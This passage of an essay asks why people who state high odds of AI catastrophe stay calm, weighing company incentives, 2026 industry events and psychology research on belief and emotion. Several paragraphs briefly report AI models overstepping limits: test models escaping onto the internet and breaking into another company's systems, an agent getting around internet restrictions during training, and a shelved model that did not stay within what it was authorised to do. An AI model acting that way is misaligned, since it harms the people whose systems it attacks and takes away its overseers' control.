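The policies that companies ask for are better evidence of commercial interest. In July 2026 Anthropic did not sign a public statement in favour of open, downloadable models. According to the programmer Simon Willison, it instead called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a competitor's outputs. Both positions would help a company that sells access to closed models. Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on open models, and people who fear the misuse of AI have non-commercial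 reasons to worry about open models. Anthropic's warnings suit its business, but they could still be sincere.

### Convenient reasons and loose words

People can also talk themselves into thinking that work they enjoy is safe. One sign of this would be that their reasons change while their conduct stays the same. The late appearance of China as a justification fits this, and so does Altman's growing optimism, although he may have been reassured by how well ChatGPT behaved. Selection could produce the same pattern without anyone changing their mind. Yudkowsky and Soares, who spoke to many of the founders before they started their companies, argue that the people most afraid of superhuman AI chose not to start one, and that the founders were people who had found a reason to expect success.

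Professionals can also get used to a risk with no greed involved. *Making Sense of the Death Race* reports that for more than two decades in the mid-twentieth century, anaesthetists lost between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000, over a hundred times the later rate. They had studied the problem at length, but the rate was good by the standards of medicine and they seem to have accepted it. Researchers who casually discuss their double-digit P(doom)s may have got used to them in much the same way.

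Some of the statements may never have been forecasts. In June 2015 Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime, which sounds like a joke. Legg's "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" is closer to an admission that he did not know. A former head of OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI put his figure between 10% and 90%, which rules out very little. People who mean a number as a forecast usually attach a date to it, revise it as they learn more and let it affect their decisions. If company leaders meant what they said, they should at some point have given something up because of it.

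### What the companies gave up in 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this promise in a new version of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change may have harmed Anthropic's reputation for caution, but it removed the risk of one day having to stop, which would have harmed the company much more. The belief that others would race ahead explains the change well, since a company that stops alone loses, as Ruth's employer does in the example. Self-serving reasoning also explains it, because companies are most tempted to drop a promise when they may soon have to act on it. If Anthropic had a clear lead, we could distinguish between these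 explanations by seeing whether it slowed down.

On 28 July more than a thousand employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (6abc, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into another company's systems.

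Employees risked little by signing the letter, because their employers agreed with it. Axios reported that OpenAI helped to shape the wording, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) says that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. As Fortune (2026) describes it, the signatories ask for the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. The letter commits nobody to slowing down now. The signatories also accept that no company can risk slowing down alone. People in a prisoner's dilemma ought to ask for this, but so might companies that wanted to look responsible after an embarrassing accident.

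The signatories may not agree with every word either. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 of the early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. The respondents signed to draw the attention of developers, regulators or the public, often to present problems such as misinformation and lost jobs.

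The sample was small and self-selected, and the paper was coursework that had not been peer reviewed, so we cannot infer from it what most signatories thought. Still, it shows that some experts signed a warning about losing control of civilisation while mainly worrying about something else, and the same may be true of some who signed in 2026. One interviewee, the software researcher James Koppel, did fear extinction, and he argued that even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build powerful AI.

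The companies did pause training even though it set back their own work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI said it would pause all other training and tool use by its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

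These pauses left expensive computers underused, and OpenAI did not wait for its competitors to join in. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September. This suggests that a company can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks. But a company has ordinary reasons to stop using software that breaks into other people's computers, including lawsuits, angry customers and official investigations. The pauses show that OpenAI and Anthropic will make sacrifices to deal with accidents that have already happened. They are weaker evidence of what either company would sacrifice to prevent extinction. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident of its additional safeguards, so the length of the pause will be more informative than its announcement.

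The same ordinary reasons could explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI gave up or postponed revenue from the model, possibly a great deal of it. But few businesses would want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

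In an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Admitting evaluators means giving up some secrecy and convenience but need not delay a model, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. This behaviour is consistent with thinking it is useless for one company to stop alone, but also with wanting to be seen asking for a slowdown that will not happen.

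By November a joint slowdown was still hypothetical. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports Amodei's argument that slowing down could buy a year or two for safety work, and calculates what a delay might achieve. In one plan, a company puts all its computing power into safety research, then starts its original schedule late. Computing power quadruples each year in the model, so after a year's delay, work that would have needed half of the company's computing power needs only an eighth. In Gan's scenario this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of it in the first two. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 8% depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. But a leader who believed anything close to these figures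 would have a strong reason to accept the delay if others did too.

Coxon gave up equity by leaving Anthropic after four months, since employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He could have waited two more months, kept some equity and said the same things. He told Axios that because he had left early, he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. That makes him more credible than someone who resigns with a fortune, although he still holds shares in OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He may also have disliked the job or wanted an audience, and more than 100 million views are useful to a 27-year-old. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but feared what would come next, telling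 Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic and Hubinger still worked there, yet they seem to have agreed about the danger. They may have differed only about where they could do more to reduce it. Hubinger's work is meant to make the models safer, whereas Coxon's job was to help train them, so both could have made the right choice.

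## Why does a danger accepted in argument often fail to feel real?

Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger they were working on. People who study the danger for a living can have the same trouble. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has worked for Open Philanthropy, first heard about AI risk at a picnic in 2013, where he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later read the arguments and thought them strong enough to take seriously, but the danger did not feel real to him. He pictured burnt cities and starving people when he thought about nuclear war, and sores and body bags when he thought about pandemics, but very little when he thought about AI. He once asked someone at the Oxford institute where he then worked how to imagine AI killing everybody, and was told "whirling knives".

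Carlsmith met some people who were terrified, but he also met many who felt as he did. He said the argument had convinced them intellectually, but at a gut level they still expected normal life to continue. He also discussed this contrast in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk* (2023).

Carlsmith's feelings changed later, when he could see examples of what he had largely predicted. He had expected language models to improve quickly, yet he felt sudden alarm when he tried the new ones. He had also agreed when a friend told him that simulations filled with AI characters were coming. Months later, in 2023, researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated village, where they held a Valentine's Day party, and Carlsmith began to feel that he might be living in a simulation himself.

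### Accounts of calm and of dread

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks led to today's AI, says his main mission is to warn people about its dangers. In *Godfather of AI* (2025), an interview on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, he said of the threat to his children's future, "I haven't come to terms with it emotionally yet", though at 77 he felt all right about his own.

Hinton was afraid that a cyberattack could bring down a Canadian bank, so he split his and his children's money between three of them. This fear affected him more than the larger danger of superhuman AI, perhaps because a bank failure is easier to picture. But he could also act on it in an afternoon, and he had no similarly simple way to protect his children from superhuman AI.

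Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on controlling AI. He understood the argument but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally", according to Bengio's *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He carried on with his research and felt good about it. He became alarmed in the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but by then his forecast had also changed. He had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and now gave a 90% chance that it would arrive in 5 to 20 years. His fear may have followed from his new forecast, whereas Carlsmith's feelings changed although his forecast had hardly moved.

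Memories of such changes are also unreliable in their details. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that Bengio had a "visceral" reaction on encountering ChatGPT. In his own account, though, he began by looking for its failures and was impressed only after a month or two of use.

*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026) is by someone who works for an organisation focused on AI safety. In 2022, the argument that AI could cause human extinction had seemed convincing to the writer but not very real. That changed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The writer thinks the vividness of the incident removed a "protective emotional buffer", but still reports being partly in denial. The writer's beliefs also changed, as Bengio's did, because an AI had escaped during a test, which the writer had thought was a ridiculous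 idea.

Other people felt the dread at once. In *Diary of a Doomer*, the writer recalls seeing as a student what deep learning could do and realising that real AI might be a couple of decades away instead of a century. He was alarmed, and decided within an afternoon what to study. In *An appeal to people who are smarter than me*, a content writer prone to anxiety tried ChatGPT, feared for her job, started reading about AI and could not stop. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had thought AI too remote to worry about until it began to do things he had believed impossible. In an interview that *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* quotes, he said he found it terrifying and thought about it "practically all the time, every single day". Much of his terror was about machines making people insignificant, and he was unsure whether they would destroy humanity.

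These people chose to write or talk about their feelings, probably because they found them remarkable, so we can't tell how common either reaction is. But their accounts do show that the argument itself doesn't always leave people calm, so an explanation has to cover both Carlsmith and the student who became alarmed within an afternoon.

Some people may also keep the danger from feeling real on purpose. In a clip played to Hinton on The Diary Of A CEO, Elon Musk was asked what careers children should choose when AI may soon do everything better. He said he needed "deliberate suspension of disbelief" to stay motivated. He was talking about work losing its point, but people could avoid thinking about extinction in the same way. Unlike people who fail to imagine the danger, those who avoid thinking about it presumably find it upsetting already.

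### A calm that argument doesn't reach

In *Alief and Belief* (2008), the philosopher Tamar Gendler describes tourists on a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon. They believe the glass will hold, or they would not have stepped onto it, but they still tremble. Gendler calls this automatic response an alief. It combines how a situation appears, a feeling, and an urge to act. The tourist sees a long drop, feels afraid and wants to step back. Habit and instinct link the three, so the drop still frightens a tourist who has learned how strong the glass is.

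Unlike the tourist, who is afraid while safe, Ruth feels safe even though she thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. Her case has the same three parts. She sees a quiet office and a model that answers politely, she feels at ease, and she gets on with her work. The argument for the risk doesn't change anything she sees, so she can accept every step of it and feel no different.

A danger can feel less real when the people around you ignore it. A comment on Tobes's *No one in my org puts money in their pension* describes how hard it is to live among people who act as if there were no danger and assume their lives will resemble their parents'. The commenter often slips into thinking the same way.

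Alief describes this gap well, but it doesn't explain why the thought of nuclear war could frighten Carlsmith, since his office looked just as peaceful when he thought about missiles. Some philosophers also doubt that we need the word. Eric Mandelbaum, in *Against Alief* (2013), argues that if an alief has enough content to explain what people do, then it is just a belief. On his view the tourist has two conflicting beliefs, and presumably Ruth does too. The choice of word affects whether we count her calm as part of what she thinks about AI or as something that merely happens to her.

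### Having something to picture

Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argue in *Risk as Feelings* that people judge how likely and how bad a danger is, but also react to it emotionally. The emotion depends on how vividly they can imagine the outcome, how soon it would come, and whether they have experienced anything like it. It then influences what they do, sometimes against their own judgement. A person can therefore judge a danger to be serious but feel little about it if it is hard to imagine.

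*Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) tested whether people pay less attention to probability when an outcome is emotional. Students were asked how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or getting a short, painful electric shock. The median student would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99% chance, compared with $7 and $10 for the shock. Raising the chance from 1% to 99% therefore multiplied the median payment by 18 for the money, but by less than one and a half for the shock.

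If people react to AI as these students did to the shock, Ruth would be about as frightened by a 2% chance of catastrophe as by a 20% chance if she could picture it. If she couldn't, she would feel little at either. We could then infer hardly anything from her calm, or from a colleague's fear, about how likely each of them thinks the catastrophe is.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looked in 2001. The same article reported that students preferred $50 to a kiss from a favourite film star when either was certain, but preferred the kiss when each had only a 1% chance. The Many Labs 2 project (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated this test with about 7,000 people in many countries and did not find the reversal. It did not repeat the shock experiment, but in *Valuing Money and Things*, McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) proposed a different explanation for results like that one: people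 can multiply $20 by a probability, but can't do the same with a shock because it has no price. They found a similar neglect of probability with ordinary objects that arouse little emotion. Extinction has no price either, so Ruth's feelings might not depend on its probability even if emotion had nothing to do with the students' answers.

Vividness is separate from probability, and Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) tested its effect by asking people how much they would pay for flight insurance. On average, people offered $14.12 for cover against death from terrorism and $12.03 for cover against death from any cause, even though the second policy also covered terrorism. The word "terrorism" presumably brought a scene to mind. However, the sample was small, and a two-dollar difference is weak evidence of how people respond to a danger on the scale of extinction.

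Carlsmith's experience fits this explanation better than any of the others. Nuclear war was no nearer in time or more certain to happen than AI, but he had seen what bombed cities look like. His alarm about AI grew once he could see and talk to the systems, even though he had expected them. Hinton seems to think images matter too. Fortune quotes him saying that the best way to understand the danger emotionally is to picture people raising a tiger cub.

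People already have plenty of pictures of AI catastrophe, from *The Terminator* onwards, but Carlsmith did not use them. He seems to have assumed that the real future could not look like anything in science fiction, so he had no picture of it at all. It seems that a vivid image makes a danger feel real only if the person takes the image seriously. A film of a robot uprising may even make the danger feel less real, because people come to associate it with things that only happen in films.

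### Liking the technology

The psychologist Paul Slovic coined the name "affect heuristic" for a shortcut in which people judge a technology's risks and benefits by their general feeling about it, instead of weighing them up. If they like the technology, they judge its benefits high and its risks low, and if they dislike it they do the reverse. Their judgements of risk and benefit therefore tend to move in opposite directions, even though dangerous technologies often have large benefits, since nobody would put up with them otherwise.

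In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) told people about either the risks or the benefits of a technology, such as nuclear power, and asked them to judge the other. People who read that its benefits were large tended to rate its risks lower, though they had learnt nothing about the risks. Efendić and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*. They put the original correlation between risk and benefit at −.74, with a 95% confidence interval from −.92 to −.30, and again found a strong negative relation in two larger studies. But telling people that a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier, so that part of the original result did not replicate. The heuristic has a better replication record than the claim about probability and emotion. However, people might also infer low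 risk from high benefit without feeling anything, for instance by assuming that regulators would not allow a useful product to be dangerous.

People have many reasons to like AI. Hinton told The Diary Of A CEO that the atomic bomb was good for only one thing, while AI will be magnificent in healthcare and education. Someone whose chatbot has just explained a medical test result kindly and correctly may find it hard to see the same technology as a threat to humanity.

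But this would make Ruth judge the risk low, and she judges it high. The affect heuristic seems to better explain her colleague who puts the chance at one in a thousand, since someone who enjoys working with the models could reach that number because they like them. It could also produce the opposite error in people who hate AI companies for other reasons and find every alarming claim believable. For Ruth, it explains at most why her estimate does not disturb her. She reached it through an argument, but when she thinks of AI, she thinks of the models she knows and likes.

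### Distance

According to construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people think about distant events in general terms and about near ones in detail. Someone moving house next year thinks of a fresh start, but the day before the move she thinks of boxes. An event can be distant in time or space, or because it would happen to strangers or is unlikely. With less detail, there is less to picture and so, according to the previous explanation, less to fear.

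An AI catastrophe seems distant in some of these ways. It would come years from now, if at all, and nothing like it has ever happened. But it would happen to Ruth and her family, not only to strangers.

*Does Temporal Distance Influence Abstraction?* (Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, 2021) reports a large preregistered test, meaning that the analysis plan was published beforehand. Participants thought about a time either one day or one year away, then chose between concrete and abstract descriptions of everyday acts, such as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house" for locking a door. Those thinking a year ahead chose more of the abstract descriptions (d = 0.28, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.46). The average person in that group chose more abstract descriptions than about 61% of the other group.

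This effect is real but small. An earlier meta-analysis of more than 200 experiments found a medium average effect of distance, but Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed that literature and concluded that journals' preference for positive results had greatly inflated the estimate. Even where the effect appears, it concerns which words people choose. A small shift towards phrases like "securing the house" gives little reason to expect that moving a catastrophe from 2046 to 2030 would make people much more worried.

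Carlsmith's comparison with nuclear war suggests that distance in time is not the main explanation, since he had no date for a nuclear war either. Hofstadter's account supports that explanation, because he had long accepted that machines could in principle rival people but did not worry while he thought it would take hundreds of years. But he too changed his forecast, and anyone should worry more about a danger they come to expect in their lifetime.

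### Telling people that AI is near

Unlike these personal accounts, an experiment can vary the date while holding other things fixed. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes one that Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI and robotics to become able to replace workers in many jobs, from software engineers to nurses. One group read that this would happen by 2026, another by 2030 and the third by 2060. A fourth group read no forecast.

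People who read forecasts with earlier dates were generally no more worried about job losses than people who read later ones. They were also no more in favour of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, reading any forecast made people more concerned about technological unemployment but did not change their policy views. When the groups were compared separately, only the one that read about 2060 was significantly more worried about job losses than the group that read nothing, according to UC Merced. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable.

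If nearness were enough to produce fear, the group that read about 2026 should have been the most worried, but it was not. This is a serious problem for campaigners who hope that short timelines will alarm people. It is weaker evidence against the psychological theory, because participants barely changed their own estimates of when jobs would disappear. Someone who reads "2026" and doesn't believe it has not come to think of the event as near, so the experiment cannot show how he would feel if he expected it in two years.

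The effect might also have been too small to detect. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between two groups. In the test by Sánchez and colleagues, distance shifted people's choice of words by 0.28 standard deviations. If half of that shift carried over into worry, the effect would be 0.14, and Menon and Zhang would have had about a 30% chance of missing it. If only a quarter carried over, the chance of missing it would have been about 75%.

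Their experiment also leaves open how people would respond to a closer date for extinction, because it concerned jobs. Most adults have lost a job or seen a friend lose one, so they can already picture unemployment, and a closer date would add little detail. They have no such memories of an AI catastrophe. For a catastrophe, a near date might matter more, by prompting people to imagine it for the first time, or it might make the claim sound absurd. People can also prepare for losing a job, whereas those who can do nothing about a danger may think about it less as it gets closer. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with extinction in place of unemployment.

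Other results suggest that changing people's view of their own risk may have more effect than changing the date. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, report that workers' policy preferences and intentions at work respond to how likely they think they are to lose their own jobs to automation. A worker who reads that AI will transform the economy by 2030 may still assume that her own job is safe.

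Direct contact with AI does not reliably make people afraid either, even though it provides plenty of concrete detail. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults. Using generative AI did not make them feel more at risk and made them like the technology more, but they nevertheless became more supportive of progressive social policies. Carlsmith felt alarm when he tried a new model, but he already had an argument about where such models might lead. Most people probably came away with a vivid impression of a helpful program.

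### Whether the mind has a gut and a head

People who discuss AI risk often explain the gap with a theory of two kinds of thinking, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman usually calls System 1 (fast and automatic) and System 2 (slow and deliberate). *How to emotionally grasp the risks of AI safety* suggests that emotional responses come mostly from System 1, so changing one's mind is not enough to change them, and recommends visualising the danger instead. On this theory, Ruth does not feel the danger because she has accepted the argument only through System 2 thinking.

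Psychologists disagree about how far dual-process theories are true. Popular versions describe one kind of thinking as fast, unconscious, effortless, emotional and prone to error, and the other as slow, conscious, effortful, logical and reliable. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, who helped develop these theories, use a single defining difference instead of these lists. Some processes run automatically once triggered, while others depend on working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and manipulate. People use the second kind to reason about situations that are not in front of them. Evans and Stanovich say that differences in speed and error often accompany this distinction but are not part of the definition.

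In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh object that the features on the lists do not come in two sets. An experienced driver steers with little effort, as in one kind of thinking, but she also means to drive and can stop when she likes, as in the other. If a process can be conscious or not, intended or not, effortful or not, and controllable or not, there are 16 possible combinations. Melnikoff and Bargh argue that nobody has shown that mental processes fall mainly into two of them. Evans, Stanovich and several colleagues replied that they had never claimed that processes divide this way. The reply seems a fair defence of their own narrow theory, but it doesn't support people who use the long lists, as most discussions of AI risk do.

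The case for linking fast thinking with error has also weakened. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In seven studies reported in *The Smart System 1* (2019), Bence Bago and Wim De Neys had people answer under time pressure while holding a pattern in memory, which left little room for deliberate thought, and then answer again at their own pace. Many of the people whose final answer was right had already been right under pressure, although psychologists had long assumed that such people first think of 10 cents and then correct themselves.

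So a quick response can be a logical one, perhaps because the person has practised that kind of problem. This could help explain why the student felt alarmed within an afternoon. He had already thought about AI, so he may have quickly grasped what the new results implied. His fear could have come from reasoning, and Carlsmith's blankness from a lack of practice in imagining how an AI catastrophe would happen. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the puzzle has a correct answer that anyone can check, and solving it involves no fear.

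### What "gut" and "head" can safely mean

Even people who use the word "gut" carefully do not always mean the same thing by it. Carlsmith uses it for what he feels and automatically expects. Hinton told The Diary Of A CEO that he often gives a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping people out, but that the figure is "just gut", and Fortune reports that he has also called it a "wild guess". He means an estimate that he did not calculate. That estimate is quite alarming, yet he says he has not come to terms with the danger emotionally. The writer who felt the risk in 2026 had likewise based a P(doom) of 5% to 15% on "vibes". A stated probability can come from a hunch, so giving a number does not show that someone reasoned their way to it.

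Here, "head" means what a person concludes on reflection and is willing to stand by, and "gut" means what she feels and expects when she isn't considering the question. Ruth concludes that the risk is 20%, but her gut feeling is calm. These terms don't imply that her brain has two separate systems, or that either head or gut is more often right. Her calm might come from never having imagined the danger, or from years of watching models fail in harmless ways, experience she couldn't easily put into an argument. Whether she should trust that calm depends partly on where it comes from.

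Ruth's gut also covers both what she fears and what she expects, which need not go together. Someone can feel no fear and yet not be surprised when a model does something dangerous, or feel afraid every night and still book a holiday on the assumption that next summer will be like the last. A friend who wanted to understand Ruth better could ask her how often she feels afraid and, on another day, where she thinks she will be living in 2050.

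## Are professed beliefs about AI catastrophe a different kind of belief?

Ruth might tell that friend about the garden she hopes to have in 2050, an hour after warning a colleague that AI could kill everyone before then. The two remarks are consistent if she puts the risk at 20%, but some philosophers and psychologists would suspect another explanation. They think "belief" covers two states of mind, and that people can sincerely profess one kind for years without using it to plan anything. If Ruth's 20% is a belief of that kind, we should not expect it to affect how she saves for her pension or how well she sleeps.

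### Believing that a claim is true

Sperber (1997), in *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs*, compares "belief" to "jade", a single word for two minerals that look alike but differ chemically. Sperber calls a belief intuitive if a person simply treats it as a fact. For example, someone who sees leaves under a bare tree believes the tree has shed them, and reasons from this without asking herself how she knows. A reflective belief is embedded in another belief that gives a reason to accept it, such as "my teacher, who knows about this, says that..." or "there is a proof that...".

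People who trust a source often come to believe its claims directly, as when a railway employee tells them the time of a train. They can't do this with a claim they only half understand. One of Sperber's examples is a girl called Lisa, who thinks "the Sun" is the name of a single object. Her science teacher says there are millions of suns. She trusts him and will repeat the claim, and she can work out that there must be many of whatever suns are. But she can't yet store it as a plain fact, because she doesn't have the general concept of a sun, so she believes it only as something her teacher says.

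A reflective belief can also be precise and very firm. Sperber points out that even before Fermat's conjecture was proved in 1994, mathematicians were surer of it than people are of most facts about the world. He thinks many scientific beliefs are reflective even for scientists, who can use them only by reasoning deliberately. Someone can hold the same belief both reflectively and intuitively at once, and a reflective idea can become intuitive with practice, as when a child no longer has to work out which numbers are odd.

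On this account, most beliefs about AI catastrophe are probably reflective, since nobody has seen one. Ruth believes there is a good argument for the danger, while a newspaper reader may believe that famous scientists say there is a danger. Her sceptical colleague's view is reflective too if he bases it on an argument about what language models can't do. Calling a view about AI reflective is therefore not a criticism. When Carlsmith became alarmed by systems he had already predicted, his reflective belief may have been turning into an intuitive one.

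### The frightened witness

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier uses Sperber's distinction to explain why people who profess terrible conspiracy theories often seem so relaxed. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he says that an employee who sees the boss shredding documents and has good evidence of serious wrongdoing will keep quiet, out of fear for his job or even his life. By contrast, people openly claim that the CIA organised the 11 September 2001 attacks, although an all-powerful and murderous CIA could easily have them killed. Mercier concludes that they don't hold the belief intuitively.

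Mercier's best-known example is Pizzagate, a rumour from 2016 that senior Democrats were abusing children at a pizzeria in Washington. According to an article in The Conversation, Edgar Maddison Welch drove there with assault weapons to free the victims. Someone else who endorsed the rumour left a bad review of the pizza and mentioned bringing their own children to the restaurant. Mercier thinks Welch believed the rumour intuitively, while the reviewer believed it only reflectively.

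People who warn about AI also speak freely, but this doesn't show that they are insincere. Mercier's employee keeps quiet because the conspirators could punish him. The AI that Ruth fears doesn't exist yet, so it can't punish her, and the companies trying to build it publish warnings of their own. Someone who believes in the danger ought to warn others. The test would work better on a person who claimed that AI companies murder their critics but went to their parties without fear. The senior researchers who, Coxon reports, hide their fear from the press are a little more like Mercier's employee, although they may only want to sound sensible.

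The Pizzagate argument resembles the claim that anyone who really expected AI to kill everyone would turn to violence. This reasoning is less convincing when applied to AI, because the Pizzagate rumour was about children held in one building, whom a believer could try to rescue, and people who fear AI have no comparable rescue to attempt.

### Factual belief and religious credence

The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen (2014) makes a sharper division in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, between factual belief and what he calls "religious credence". By credence he means an attitude closer to make-believe, which expresses a person's values and group membership, rather than a probability. An article by the broadcaster WGBH (2014) gives the example of Devon, who factually believes that humans evolved more than 100,000 years ago and religiously believes that God created them less than 10,000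 years ago. If these are two different attitudes, Devon can hold both without simply being confused.

Van Leeuwen has several tests for telling factual beliefs from religious credences. Factual beliefs change in response to evidence, while religious credences largely don't. Factual beliefs also guide action and reasoning wherever they are relevant, even in games. Children who pretend that a lump of Play-Doh is a biscuit still know not to bite it. Another test is voluntary control, since a person can't just decide to believe that it is raining but may be able to choose a religious commitment.

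Some experiments suggest that religious beliefs affect people mainly in religious settings. *Believing in Shmeliefs* (Levy, 2024) describes several, although Levy disagrees with Van Leeuwen about what they show. Christians bid more in charity auctions on Sundays than on other days. Hindus played economic games more generously near a temple, and Muslims gave more to charity just after the call to prayer. People are also far more likely to pray for a cancer to go into remission than for a severed leg to grow back, though an all-powerful God could do either.

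Nobody knows how many religious people fit this description. A review of Van Leeuwen's later book *Religion as Make-Believe* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he gives no systematic evidence about this, and that some believers have only one picture of the world, which includes God's creation. Camping's followers seem to have been believers of that sort, since they turned down money that they would have received after the date when the world was predicted to end.

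### Explaining the same behaviour with one kind of belief

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks we don't need a second kind of belief. In *Belief and the failure to act or infer*, he points out that we take most of our views on difficult subjects from people we trust, and often learn little more than the bare claim. Even people who have studied evolution at college tend to reason in ways that conflict with it, because the theory is hard to understand. They believe it without knowing what follows from it. They may also reasonably ignore an argument against evolution, assuming that experts have already dealt with the argument.

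This explanation doesn't work for Pizzagate, where it was obvious what a believer should do. Levy thinks most people who said they believed the rumour did not. If the polls were accurate, several hundred thousand believers lived within easy driving distance of the pizzeria, and thousands of them owned guns. He cites a study that flagged 55% of those who professed the belief as probably insincere.

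Levy also thinks some people mistake a fantasy for a belief. They start by playing detective, enjoy it, and forget that it is a game. If they ask themselves whether they really believe that a vaccine is meant to kill people, they think of a more modest claim, such as that drug companies have manipulated trials, and feel reassured. People could do the same with AI. Someone who enjoys announcing that everyone will be dead by 2030 might justify this to himself by recalling that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, while someone who enjoys calling the danger a fairy tale might recall that chatbots still make silly mistakes.

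Levy and Van Leeuwen also disagree about religion itself. Levy argues in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs* that ordinary factual beliefs depend on context too, and that religious ones often guide behaviour outside religious settings. Van Leeuwen defends his division between factual and religious belief against this criticism in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*.

Eric Mandelbaum, who argued against alief, also opposes dividing belief into different kinds. In *Belief*, Porot and Mandelbaum propose that the mind stores beliefs in separate fragments and that each situation activates only some of them. The beliefs within a fragment are consistent with each other but may contradict those in another. People say in one situation that they can't live without their partners and in another that they can't stand them, and on this theory they believe both. A seminar on AI might activate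 Ruth's belief in the danger, while a meeting with a mortgage adviser might activate her equally genuine belief that the next thirty years will be like the last.

Porot and Mandelbaum add that intuitive and reflective beliefs seem to follow the same psychological laws. Repeating a statement makes people more likely to believe it, even an obviously false one like "The Earth is a perfect square", and there is no evidence that repetition affects the two kinds of belief differently. This is a good reason not to separate the two kinds without strong evidence. But the theory of fragments can explain almost any inconsistency after the fact. To test it on Ruth, we would have to predict which situations activate which of her beliefs before she acts.

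### What ordinary people think belief is

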